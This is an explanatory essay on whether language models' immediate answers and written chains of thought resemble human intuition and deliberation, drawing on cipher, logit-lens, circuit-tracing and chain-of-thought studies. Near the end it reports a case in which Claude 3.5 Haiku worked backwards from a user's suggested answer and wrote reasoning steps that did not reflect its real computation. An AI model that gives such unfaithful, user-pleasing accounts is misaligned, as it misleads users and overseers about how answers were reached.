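Tests borrowed from psychology look for mistakes people are known to make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started instead from what language models learn to do, which is predict text. They reasoned that such a system should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

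One test of GPT-4 used a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Springfield" becomes "Fcevatsvryq". To decode a message, you move each letter back 13 places, whether or not the message makes sense. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

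P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side, the probability of a decoded sentence given the coded message, is proportional to how well the sentence fits the message multiplied by how probable the sentence is in general. Suppose a coded message decodes to a sentence ending in "a bridge of their owl", and the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. To use invented figures, "owl" might fit the message 20 times better than "own", but "own" might be 1,000 times more probable at the end of that sentence. "Own" would then be 50 times more probable overall. GPT-4 did write "own" for this message. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, "own" could not fit the message at all, and the word's general probability would make no difference.

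McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should answer as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so. Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly reversed a sequence of words 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% of the time when it was a jumble. It also did better when the task itself was common. In a test that used the same set of correct answers for two formulas, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

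These don't look like the mistakes of a person in a hurry. Hardly anyone can decode a cipher at a glance, and someone working letter by letter should decode "owl" about as well as "own". This is only an expectation, because the researchers did not test people. They also suspect that people would sometimes make the same substitution. Readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as saying the daughter received the candle. The difference between people and models may therefore be one of degree.

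In the same paper, GPT-4 made an unusual mistake on a version of the bat-and-ball problem. A pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. The usual human shortcut gives 50 cents for the pen, but the right answer is 25 cents. When told to answer first and explain afterwards, GPT-4 said $1.25. In its explanation, it correctly gave the pencil's price as $2.25 but then wrote that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, which matched its first answer. This is only one example, but it shows that a puzzle designed to provoke a human mistake can lead a model to make a different one.

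Reasoning models still show these effects, but less strongly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens before answering when the right answer was improbable. On the original tests, it did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones, but it did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tests harder. Since o1 wrote a long chain of thought, haste can't be the whole reason for its errors. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, and these results don't show how large the effect is in them.

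### Counting letters

Language models became known for miscounting the letters in a word, which can look careless. Halimeh and colleagues used letter counting to check that their two reasoning settings corresponded to System 1 and System 2. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with reasoning set to high, and most of the improvement was on made-up words.

A person counting the letters in "Springfield" can see them all, though it is easy to skip one. A language model receives the word as one or more tokens, which are vocabulary entries that don't show their letters, so it can count the letters only if it learned the tokens' spellings in training. A chain of thought helps partly because the model can write each letter as a separate token and then count those tokens. Because the difficulty comes from the form of the input, a miscount is poor evidence that the model answers hastily.

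Tokens are only part of the explanation. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, both were right more than 99% of the time. A model can therefore spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The probability of the answer is again part of the reason. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also gave 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. The models were also better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59.

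### Copied mistakes

Even when models and people make the same mistake, the model may have just copied it. People write down bad arguments as well as good ones, and base training rewards a model for predicting both. So a model could accept the argument about state capitals in Illinois because people have accepted many arguments like it, regardless of why they did.

Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility and offer another. In daily life, believable conclusions are usually true, so people who rely on believability are usually right. Most text is believable too, so relying on believability also helps a model predict it. On this explanation, people and models have the same bias because it is useful to both, and models need not have copied it from people.

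These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at finished models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases in models and concluded that they originate in base training and that later training can shift them. Both explanations fit that result, because a model could copy mistakes or learn a useful bias during base training. A better experiment would train one model on a set of texts and another on the same texts with as many of the faulty arguments as possible removed. If both models developed the bias equally, copying would be an unlikely cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend this general kind of experiment, in which researchers change a model's training and test whether the bias still appears.

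The simplest form of copying can't easily explain some of the evidence. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to price puzzles that the researchers had just created, so it can't have memorised those answers. It might have learned to subtract by copying people's mistakes, but it could also have learned this from ordinary sums. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, subtracting is correct. A model that also subtracts in the trick version, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball, is answering an easier question in place of a hard one, which is how Daniel Kahneman described many human errors.

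The link between a model's confidence and people's response times is also hard to explain as copying, because ordinary text doesn't record how long its writer hesitated. But the link was fairly weak for the syllogisms and absent for the card task. Unusual wording might also slow people down and make a model less certain for different reasons.

The choice of tests can exaggerate the agreement between models and people. McCoy and colleagues note that many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so any two accurate systems will agree on most questions, however they work. Tests designed for people can also miss mistakes that only models make, such as GPT-4's trouble with "owl", which bat-and-ball puzzles alone would not have revealed.

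Shared mistakes are good evidence that some models behaved like people on certain tasks, but poor evidence that they reached their answers in the same way. When people answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, they may also have a faint sense that the answer is 5 cents. A model's written answer can't show whether two answers compete in a similar way inside the network.

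## What does a model compute before it produces one token?

Someone who asks a language model for the capital of Illinois sees the answer but not the calculation behind it. People who dismiss such answers as mere association assume that the calculation is simple. They think "capital" and "Illinois" trigger "Springfield" like a reflex, because the words often appear near each other in text. Skilled human intuition seems to involve more than that. A chess master can spot a good move in a position they have never seen, which a fixed link between one stimulus and one response couldn't explain.

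Researchers can now examine a model's calculation by reading the numbers that pass between its layers, and by changing them.

### Reading a prediction halfway through

Normally, only the last layer's numbers become a prediction. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist converted the earlier layers' numbers too. Researchers call this technique the logit lens, after another name for the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They take the list of numbers h at some layer ℓ, rescale it as the model rescales its final list, and multiply it by W, the grid of numbers that the model uses to turn its final list into scores:

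prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(rescale(h_ℓ) × W)

The result at the last layer is the model's actual next-token distribution. The result at layer 20 of a 40-layer model is the distribution the model would produce if it skipped the remaining 20 layers.

The logit lens works well only if the middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, and they may not. A later method, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained on ordinary text to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. These corrections deal with differences in format, but they might also pick up information that the model's later layers ignore, so a result is more convincing if both methods find it.

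### Chicago against Springfield, layer by layer

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to see whether a tempting wrong answer leads in the middle layers before the right one overtakes it. They tested 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. All 18 were base models. They also tested two models that recognise images. The tests came from six domains:

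| Domain | Example | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | "The capital of Illinois is" | Chicago |
| Choosing between two cities | The same, after a sentence that names both | Chicago |
| Classifying animals | "A whale is a type of" | Fish |
| Gender | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother is a… | Man |
| Syllogisms | Is this argument valid? | The answer that fits people's beliefs |
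| Recognising objects | A distorted picture of a chair | None |

Hu and colleagues wrote 62 items about capitals. In 42 of them, the wrong answer was the largest city in the state or country. In the other 20, it was a city that few people would mistake for the capital, such as Marseilles in France.

At each layer, the researchers calculated the log-odds of the right answer:

log-odds = ln p(right answer) − ln p(wrong answer)

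If Springfield has a probability of 0.71 and Chicago 0.26, the log-odds are 1. At −2, Chicago is about 7 times as probable as Springfield, and at −3 about 20 times.

They then defined a "change of mind" score. If the log-odds never fall below zero, the score is 0. Otherwise, it is:

change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − lowest log-odds

Take a model with three layers and log-odds of −2, −3 and +1. The lowest value is −3. The final value is positive, so the minimum of 0 and 1 is 0, and the score is 0 − (−3) = 3. A final value of +5 would give the same score, because the formula ignores how far the right answer is ahead at the end. Other sequences give different results:

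| Log-odds at layers 1, 2 and 3 | Change of mind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, +1 | 3 | Chicago led, then Springfield overtook it |
| +1, +2, +3 | 0 | Springfield led throughout |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0 | Chicago's lead kept growing |
| −2, −3, −1 | 2 | Chicago's lead shrank, but Chicago still won |

The last row shows that a model can get a positive score and still give the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues therefore also recorded the "time to decision", the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. In the first row, this is layer 3.

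Models generally had higher change-of-mind scores and later decisions when a tempting answer was competing with the right one. The researchers illustrated the effect of size with three models' results on recalling capitals:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Items with a tempting city | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | Wrong city ahead throughout | Capital ahead throughout |
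| OLMo-2 13B | 13 billion | 40 | Wrong city ahead in the middle layers, capital ahead later | Capital ahead throughout |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | Capital ahead throughout | Capital ahead throughout |

The first row resembles a person who believes the capital is Chicago, the second a person who thinks of Chicago first and then corrects themselves, and the third a person who knows at once that it's Springfield. Size may not be the only cause of the differences, because the larger models also trained on far more text.

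OLMo-2's switch is the most interesting result for the comparison with intuition because the model appears to replace its first answer with a better one before writing anything. But medium-sized models tended to have higher change-of-mind scores on all items, including those with no tempting answer. Part of the score may therefore reflect how these models form any answer, rather than how they choose between the correct answer and Chicago in particular.

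The change-of-mind score also did not rise as expected in two domains, gender and syllogisms. In both, the model has to rely on the prompt rather than on a stereotype or a belief, whereas capitals and animals only require it to recall a fact. The evidence that the model replaces a first answer with a better one is therefore weakest for the tasks that look most like reasoning.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the layers could help predict how people answer. Fifty-six Americans typed answers to the 42 questions with a tempting city, while software recorded every keystroke, including backspaces. Another 41 people chose between the two cities. The researchers first predicted people's accuracy, response times and typing from each model's final probabilities. They then added measures that drew on all the layers, one at a time, such as the change-of-mind score or the total uncertainty across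 layers.

The extra measure often improved the predictions. The same was true for animals, syllogisms and distorted pictures, for which other researchers had already collected human data. However, many pairs of measures and human responses were almost unrelated. Larger models explained more of the variation in how people chose between cities and judged syllogisms, but less in how people classified animals.

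This is evidence that some questions are hard for both people and models, but the reasons may differ. A question about South Dakota might be hard for both because its capital, Pierre, rarely comes up, rather than because a bigger city is a tempting wrong answer. People answered only the capital questions that had such a city, so the study can't show whether it slows people down as it delayed the models' decisions.

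A person unsure whether the capital of Illinois is Chicago or Springfield can take longer to think, as people often do on trick problems. But a forward pass always runs through the same number of layers, so OLMo-2 13B does no more computation for the next token when the question is about Illinois than when it is about France.

### Early layers and fast reading

The middle layers also help explain why larger language models predict text better but fit people's reading times worse, as Oh and Schuler had found. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, point out that such studies took surprisal only from the last layer. They used the logit lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 open models, repeated this with the tuned lens for 14 of them, and compared the results with 15 sets of human measurements.

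An inner layer often matched people better than the last layer did. At their best layers, larger models generally fit people at least as well as smaller ones did. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though a larger model has more layers and so more chances of a good match. In tests of reading speed with the logit lens, typically about 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best result from any last layer in its family.

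The best layer depended on what the researchers measured. In one test, people read stories at their own pace, pressing a button for each new word. In the Maze task, other people read the same stories but had to choose each word from two options. The table shows how much surprisal from different layers improved predictions of how long people took (higher is better):

| Layers | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
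|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Across the datasets, early layers tended to fit fast measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word before moving on, while later layers tended to fit slower ones, such as Maze times and the N400. Kuribayashi and colleagues see a parallel between the order of the layers and the stages of human reading.

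The parallel may have more to do with context than with time. The researchers found that early layers make predictions like those of a table listing how often each word follows the one before it, while later layers use more of the passage. The Maze task also makes readers use more context than ordinary reading does. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group found that early layers fit natural reading better, while later ones fit the difficulty of grammatically challenging sentences.

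Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm this pattern for some other measures, including the P600. In a test of 13 languages, an earlier layer was still usually best, but the best layers were deeper than in the main study. Larger models still did worse in several of those languages.

"Mere association" fairly describes a table of word pairs, so it may be roughly right for the predictions researchers can read from a model's first few layers. It is a worse description of what the later layers add.

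### Two steps in one pass

The logit lens shows which answer is ahead at a given layer, but not how the model arrived at it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept, such as Texas.

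A single artificial neuron is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and labelled features based on the texts in which they were active. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features strengthened or weakened one another to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the strength of the features in the original model.

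In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right answer, Austin, seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together, so the model might have gone directly from one to the other.

The graph showed both routes. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These then combined with features for naming a capital, and together they favoured "Austin". The researchers tested this route by changing one part at a time:

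| Change to the features | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Weakened "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Weakened "say a capital" | Words that were not capitals |
| Replaced "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last change is the most convincing because the prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin".

Another experiment tested whether such steps depend on particular words. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three prompts activated many of the same features. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages, although the researchers had to make the new features six times as strong as normal.

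In one of the arithmetic examples, "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model had to work out 9 without giving it as the answer. Features for "4 + 5" pushed towards "9", but other features that responded to the rest of the expression helped the model use 9 as a step towards 27. People who answer a trick problem correctly may hold back a tempting answer in a similar way, but this example shows only that a model can do something like this within one pass.

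These examples are all cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly. It also copies the original's decisions about which earlier words to draw on, so the graphs don't explain those decisions. The experiments show that a model can combine two facts in one pass, but not how often it does.

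*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is still unclear whether models break such questions into single steps or store the combined relation, which here would be "capital of the state containing". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, warns that much of the evidence on reasoning that models don't write out comes from toy models and artificial data, which may not represent the models people use.

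### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised this line, writing a sensible sentence and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The pass that processed the line break had, in effect, produced a short list of rhymes. Later passes could use that list before either word appeared in the text, because each layer draws on the numbers at earlier positions.

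The candidates affected the whole line. Features for "rabbit" helped the model choose the word "like", which led up to the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers weakened those features, the model wrote a different line to suit "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which made sense but no longer rhymed.

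In the carrot poem, these changes altered the ending only when the researchers made them at the line break. That is good evidence that the model had picked out a possible ending before it began the line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes start a line without planning its ending.

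Smaller models seem to plan less. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and the model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The study found no sign that the model had chosen "habit" in advance, so its working explanation is that the model improvised.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model might choose "an" instead of "a" because the next word will be "accountant". In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

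A model can store information about a rhyme without using it to plan. After a line that ends in "fright", the model's numbers may encode the "-ight" sound only because the word has just appeared. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates places in the network where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places where the model uses it. To find the second kind, the researchers replace the numbers at one place with numbers from a run that would have produced a different rhyme, then check whether the next line ends with that rhyme. The logit lens alone can't make this distinction, because it reads the numbers without changing them. It also can't show whether OLMo-2 13B's middle-layer preference for the wrong city affects the final answer.

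### Fitting words onto a line

A model also has to look ahead to predict line breaks in text with a limited line width, such as many old emails, computer code and scanned documents. It needs some idea of the next word to predict whether the line will break before it. In a document with lines of up to 35 characters, "The capital of Illinois is" uses 26 and leaves nine. A space and "Springfield" need 12, so the next token should be a line break. A space and "Chicago" need only eight, so that word would fit.

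Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, in the research on line breaks that Scott Alexander cited. The researchers wrapped text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability. It does so in several steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens to estimate how many characters the current line has used, and estimates the maximum width from earlier lines.
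2. It compares the two estimates to find how much room is left.
3. It compares the room left with the length of the word it is likely to write next.

The model represents the letter count as a point on a twisting curve in six dimensions, within its much larger list of numbers, rather than as a single number that rises with each letter. A second curve represents the width of the line. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when a certain amount of room is left on the line. Several heads respond to different amounts, and together they give a more precise estimate.

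The researchers tested this by changing the count. On a line that had used 42 of its 50 characters, they replaced the numbers for 42 with those for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed the six dimensions, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

A person writing a birthday card can see when they are running out of room and moves to the next line almost without thinking. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't see the page because it receives only tokens, but it has learned in training to quickly estimate how much room is left on the line. The two abilities serve the same purpose through very different mechanisms, although Gurnee and colleagues do compare the model's counting features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that respond to particular locations.

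The result may not apply equally to all models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the task with open models and found that size alone didn't determine how well they performed. It also found that automatically generated descriptions of features were sometimes wrong, which is a problem for any study that relies on them.

### Reflex or skill?

To get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, a model has to select the capital over other things people associate with Texas, such as Houston, oil and cowboys. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for naming a capital did this, and without them the model wrote something else. Someone could still call the two steps "mere association", but the term would then cover almost any learned connection, including the ones that lead a person to the same answer.

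The comparison with a reflex is even weaker, because a tap below the knee produces the same kick whatever the person is thinking about. The model's output depended on how several pieces of information fit together. Replacing Texas with California made the model name the capital of California, and adding "green" made it write a line that led up to "green".

This is closer to what psychologists describe in skilled people, who apply what they have learned to new cases without noticing the steps. In the line-break task, the model even checks whether a likely word fits in the space left on the line before producing a token, somewhat as Gary Klein's fire commanders tested an option by imagining the result. But imagining how a fire will spread is much harder, and none of these experiments shows a model doing anything like it in one pass.

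The evidence about people is also less direct, because researchers haven't traced a chess master's thought step by step as they traced a model's steps from Dallas to Austin. The experiments on models suggest that an immediate answer doesn't have to come from a simple process, but they don't show that people's immediate answers come from the same process as a model's.

### Where one pass runs out

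ChatGPT-4 solved most of Hagendorff's puzzles with only a short answer, but the puzzles needed just a sum or two. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested harder problems from two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME. The researchers let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write their chains of thought, then erased the chains before the models answered.

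Without their chains, the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. A model that lost 82 points solved at most 18% of the problems without its chain, and one that lost 52 points solved at most 48%. Most of these models' ability to solve such problems depended on what they had written.

These figures may underestimate what a single pass can do. Developers had trained the models to answer after a long chain of thought, so erasing it put them in an unfamiliar situation. The models were also fairly small, each with less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama-3.1 405B, and larger models may do more without a chain of thought.

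In another experiment, He and colleagues avoided the first problem by training small models from scratch to answer immediately. The task was like following five cups through a series of shuffles and giving their final order. Each shuffle was one of 60 possible rearrangements, and its effect depended on all the shuffles before it, so the model couldn't skip any.

The models did well on short series of shuffles, but on longer ones their accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models with more layers could follow more shuffles, but each still had a limit, as the researchers' mathematical analysis of fixed-depth networks predicts. Models that learned to write down the order of the cups after every shuffle solved series of every length tested, up to 128 shuffles.

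## Is written-out reasoning to a model what deliberation is to a person?

Small models could follow long series of cup shuffles only when they wrote down the order of the cups as they went. Results like this suggest a broader comparison, in which a model's immediate answer corresponds to a person's intuition and its chain of thought to deliberation. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski drew this parallel in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an early version of their study of bat-and-ball puzzles. They compared the written steps to the notebook a person uses for a calculation too long to do in their head, and suggested that the steps "serve as a System 2 process".

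In the Illinois example, written-out reasoning looks much like deliberation. A model might write, "Chicago is the biggest city, but the question asks for the capital, which is Springfield." A person who thinks of Chicago, hesitates and remembers a geography lesson could report much the same thoughts.

### Why writing steps down helps

A model with 40 layers updates its internal numbers 40 times to produce each token. If a problem takes hundreds of steps that each depend on the one before, and there is no shortcut, the model runs out of layers before it can finish. Later passes can use numbers from earlier positions in the text, but the limit remains because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced.

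When a model writes an intermediate result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so a 40-layer model can use all 40 layers to build on the result. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. A later pass then only has to add the two numbers to get 408.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the written tokens add. They studied an idealised transformer that reads a question of n tokens and may write a certain number of tokens before it answers:

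| Tokens before the answer | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not every problem that requires tracking a changing state |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Slightly more, at most |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Any problem of tracking something with a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

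The five cups are an example of something with a fixed number of states, since they can stand in only 120 orders, of which the shuffles in that experiment could produce 60. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result for shuffles of five objects. Theorists widely believe that a transformer of fixed depth can't follow such shuffles for long without written steps. The main idea in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof is that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens.

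"Can" here means only that some setting of the network's parameters would solve the problem, not that training would find it. The limits on answering without written steps also depend on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. A million forward passes for one question would usually take too much computation to be practical.

The theorems also show how a chain of thought differs from a notebook. A chess player can think about a position for ten minutes without writing or saying anything. An ordinary language model can do more steps in sequence only by producing more tokens, so any long calculation has to take place in its chain of thought.

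### Do the same problems take people and models longer?

If a chain of thought corresponds to deliberation, models should write more on problems that take people longer. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles in which a pattern of coloured squares changes according to a hidden rule. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

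Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer chains of thought. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times. Between types it was 0.97, but that figure compares only seven pairs of averages. It shows that arithmetic was quick and coloured grids were slow for both people and the model.

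The pattern also appears outside puzzles. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that the length of three models' reasoning chains predicted how long people took to make decisions about online content.

Sceptics have objected that a model may write at length however easy the question is, since one produced a long chain of reasoning even for 2 + 2. Longer questions could also both slow people down and lead to longer chains. Hu and Wang's arithmetic results help to answer these objections. Two sums such as 23 + 45 and 27 + 45 are equally long, but the second requires carrying a digit. Hu and Wang made several kinds of comparison like this between easier and harder sums, using two open models from OpenAI at three reasoning settings. The harder sums got more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some of the differences were small enough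 to be due to chance.

Chains can look like deliberation without tracking how hard people find a problem. Hu and Wang cite a study of models that had learned to imitate a reasoning model's chains. These models still wrote long chains, but the average correlation with people's times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

As with brain scores, even a high correlation would not show that people and models work in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data and found an important difference. Wang compared failed and successful attempts at the same problem, because failures across different problems usually come mostly from the harder ones. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), for example, failed attempts typically used four to six times as many tokens as successful ones, but harder problems may explain much of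 that.

On the coloured grids, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models wrote longer chains of reasoning when they failed. Models also wrote longer chains when they failed on a set of intuitive judgements, but the difference between people's successes and failures there was too small to be sure of. On a third task, about relations between things, the result for models depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight mistakes.

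Some people seem to have given up on the grids early. The quickest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Giving up can be sensible if more thought is unlikely to help. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied over 12 million games and found that players, especially strong ones, thought longer in positions where extra thought was more useful.

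Wang's evidence about models is less direct. Each model tried each problem only once, so the analysis compares models that solved a problem with models that failed it, rather than one model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Some newer models also stop early on hard problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an average of about 102,000 tokens when it failed at the easiest level and 74,000 when it failed at the hardest.

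### When thinking makes answers worse

People do some tasks worse when they think about them in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six such tasks from psychology and tested whether a chain of thought hurt models too. They expected harm in three of them, where they thought people's difficulty came from limits that models share, such as the difficulty of describing a face in words. They did not expect it in the other three. The table shows the results for GPT-4o:

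| Task | Did they expect harm? | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters follows hidden rules | Yes | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face among five pictures | Yes | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Yes | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
| Spotting a contradiction | No | 52% correct | 93% correct |
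| Judging how far to fill a glass | No | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choosing the best of four flats | No | 61% correct | 63% correct |

In the labelling task, models had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles. One feature pointed to the right label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could instead remember the label for each colour. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten. Liu and colleagues think it relied on the general rule and neglected the exceptions, as people also tend to do when asked to explain their choices.

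An experiment on choosing a flat shows why the limits of human memory matter. People saw 48 facts about four flats, one second per fact, and those who then thought about their choice did worse than those who did something else. A model doesn't have to remember the facts, because they stay in its input. On a version of this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by at least 10 percentage points with a chain of thought.

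Not every model fitted the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the letter strings with a chain of thought. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model at spotting contradictions without a chain of thought, but it did worse on two of the three sets when it used one. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Still, research on people predicted well where written reasoning would hurt models, which is good evidence that written reasoning in models and deliberation in people have similar effects on some tasks. The shared cause may be language rather than deliberation, though, because a description of a face leaves out much of what distinguishes it from other faces, whether a person or a model writes it.

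Reasoning models can also abandon correct answers on ordinary questions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave two small models 6,828 science questions with their thinking mode off and then on. Thinking changed 10.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 20.5% and 7.5%. The models could also reason from false statements as readily as from true ones. When the researchers added two misleading statements to each question, thinking improved Qwen's accuracy by only 2 points and reduced Hunyuan's by 1.

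In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted a full correct solution into models' chains of thought as if the models had written it. The models often kept reasoning, expressed doubt about the solution or abandoned it. In one case, a model wrote nearly 3,000 more tokens before accepting the answer. But the models had no indication that the solution was correct, so some checking was reasonable. The experiment also tested only small models on problems from a single mathematics competition.

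*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the chain of reasoning and then falls. Harder problems could explain part of the fall, because they tend to produce both longer chains and more mistakes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence that length itself can lower accuracy, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the fall on questions about what other people believe or intend.

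Overthinking counts only partly against the analogy, because people can also reason their way out of a good first answer. *BrainBench* (2026) found that models sometimes did this on questions about everyday physics, but that more thinking helped them understand what a speaker meant. A stronger objection would be that the written reasoning isn't how the model reaches its answer.

### Do the written steps explain the answer?

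When a person shows their working, we usually assume that the answer came from it, but a model's answer may not come from the reasoning it writes out. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving a cosine it could not work out, in a prompt where the user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would fit.

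De Varda told MIT News that reasoning models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the models reach the correct answer. He concludes that the actual computation probably takes place in an abstract form inside the network, rather than in language. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* cites earlier research which found that examples with incorrect reasoning steps could still improve a model's answers.

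The written text does help, however, since reasoning models solved far fewer competition problems once He and colleagues had erased their chains. A model may need its written tokens to reach an answer even if their ordinary meaning doesn't explain how it got there. A token could store an intermediate result, point the next pass towards a method, or let the model do more computation.

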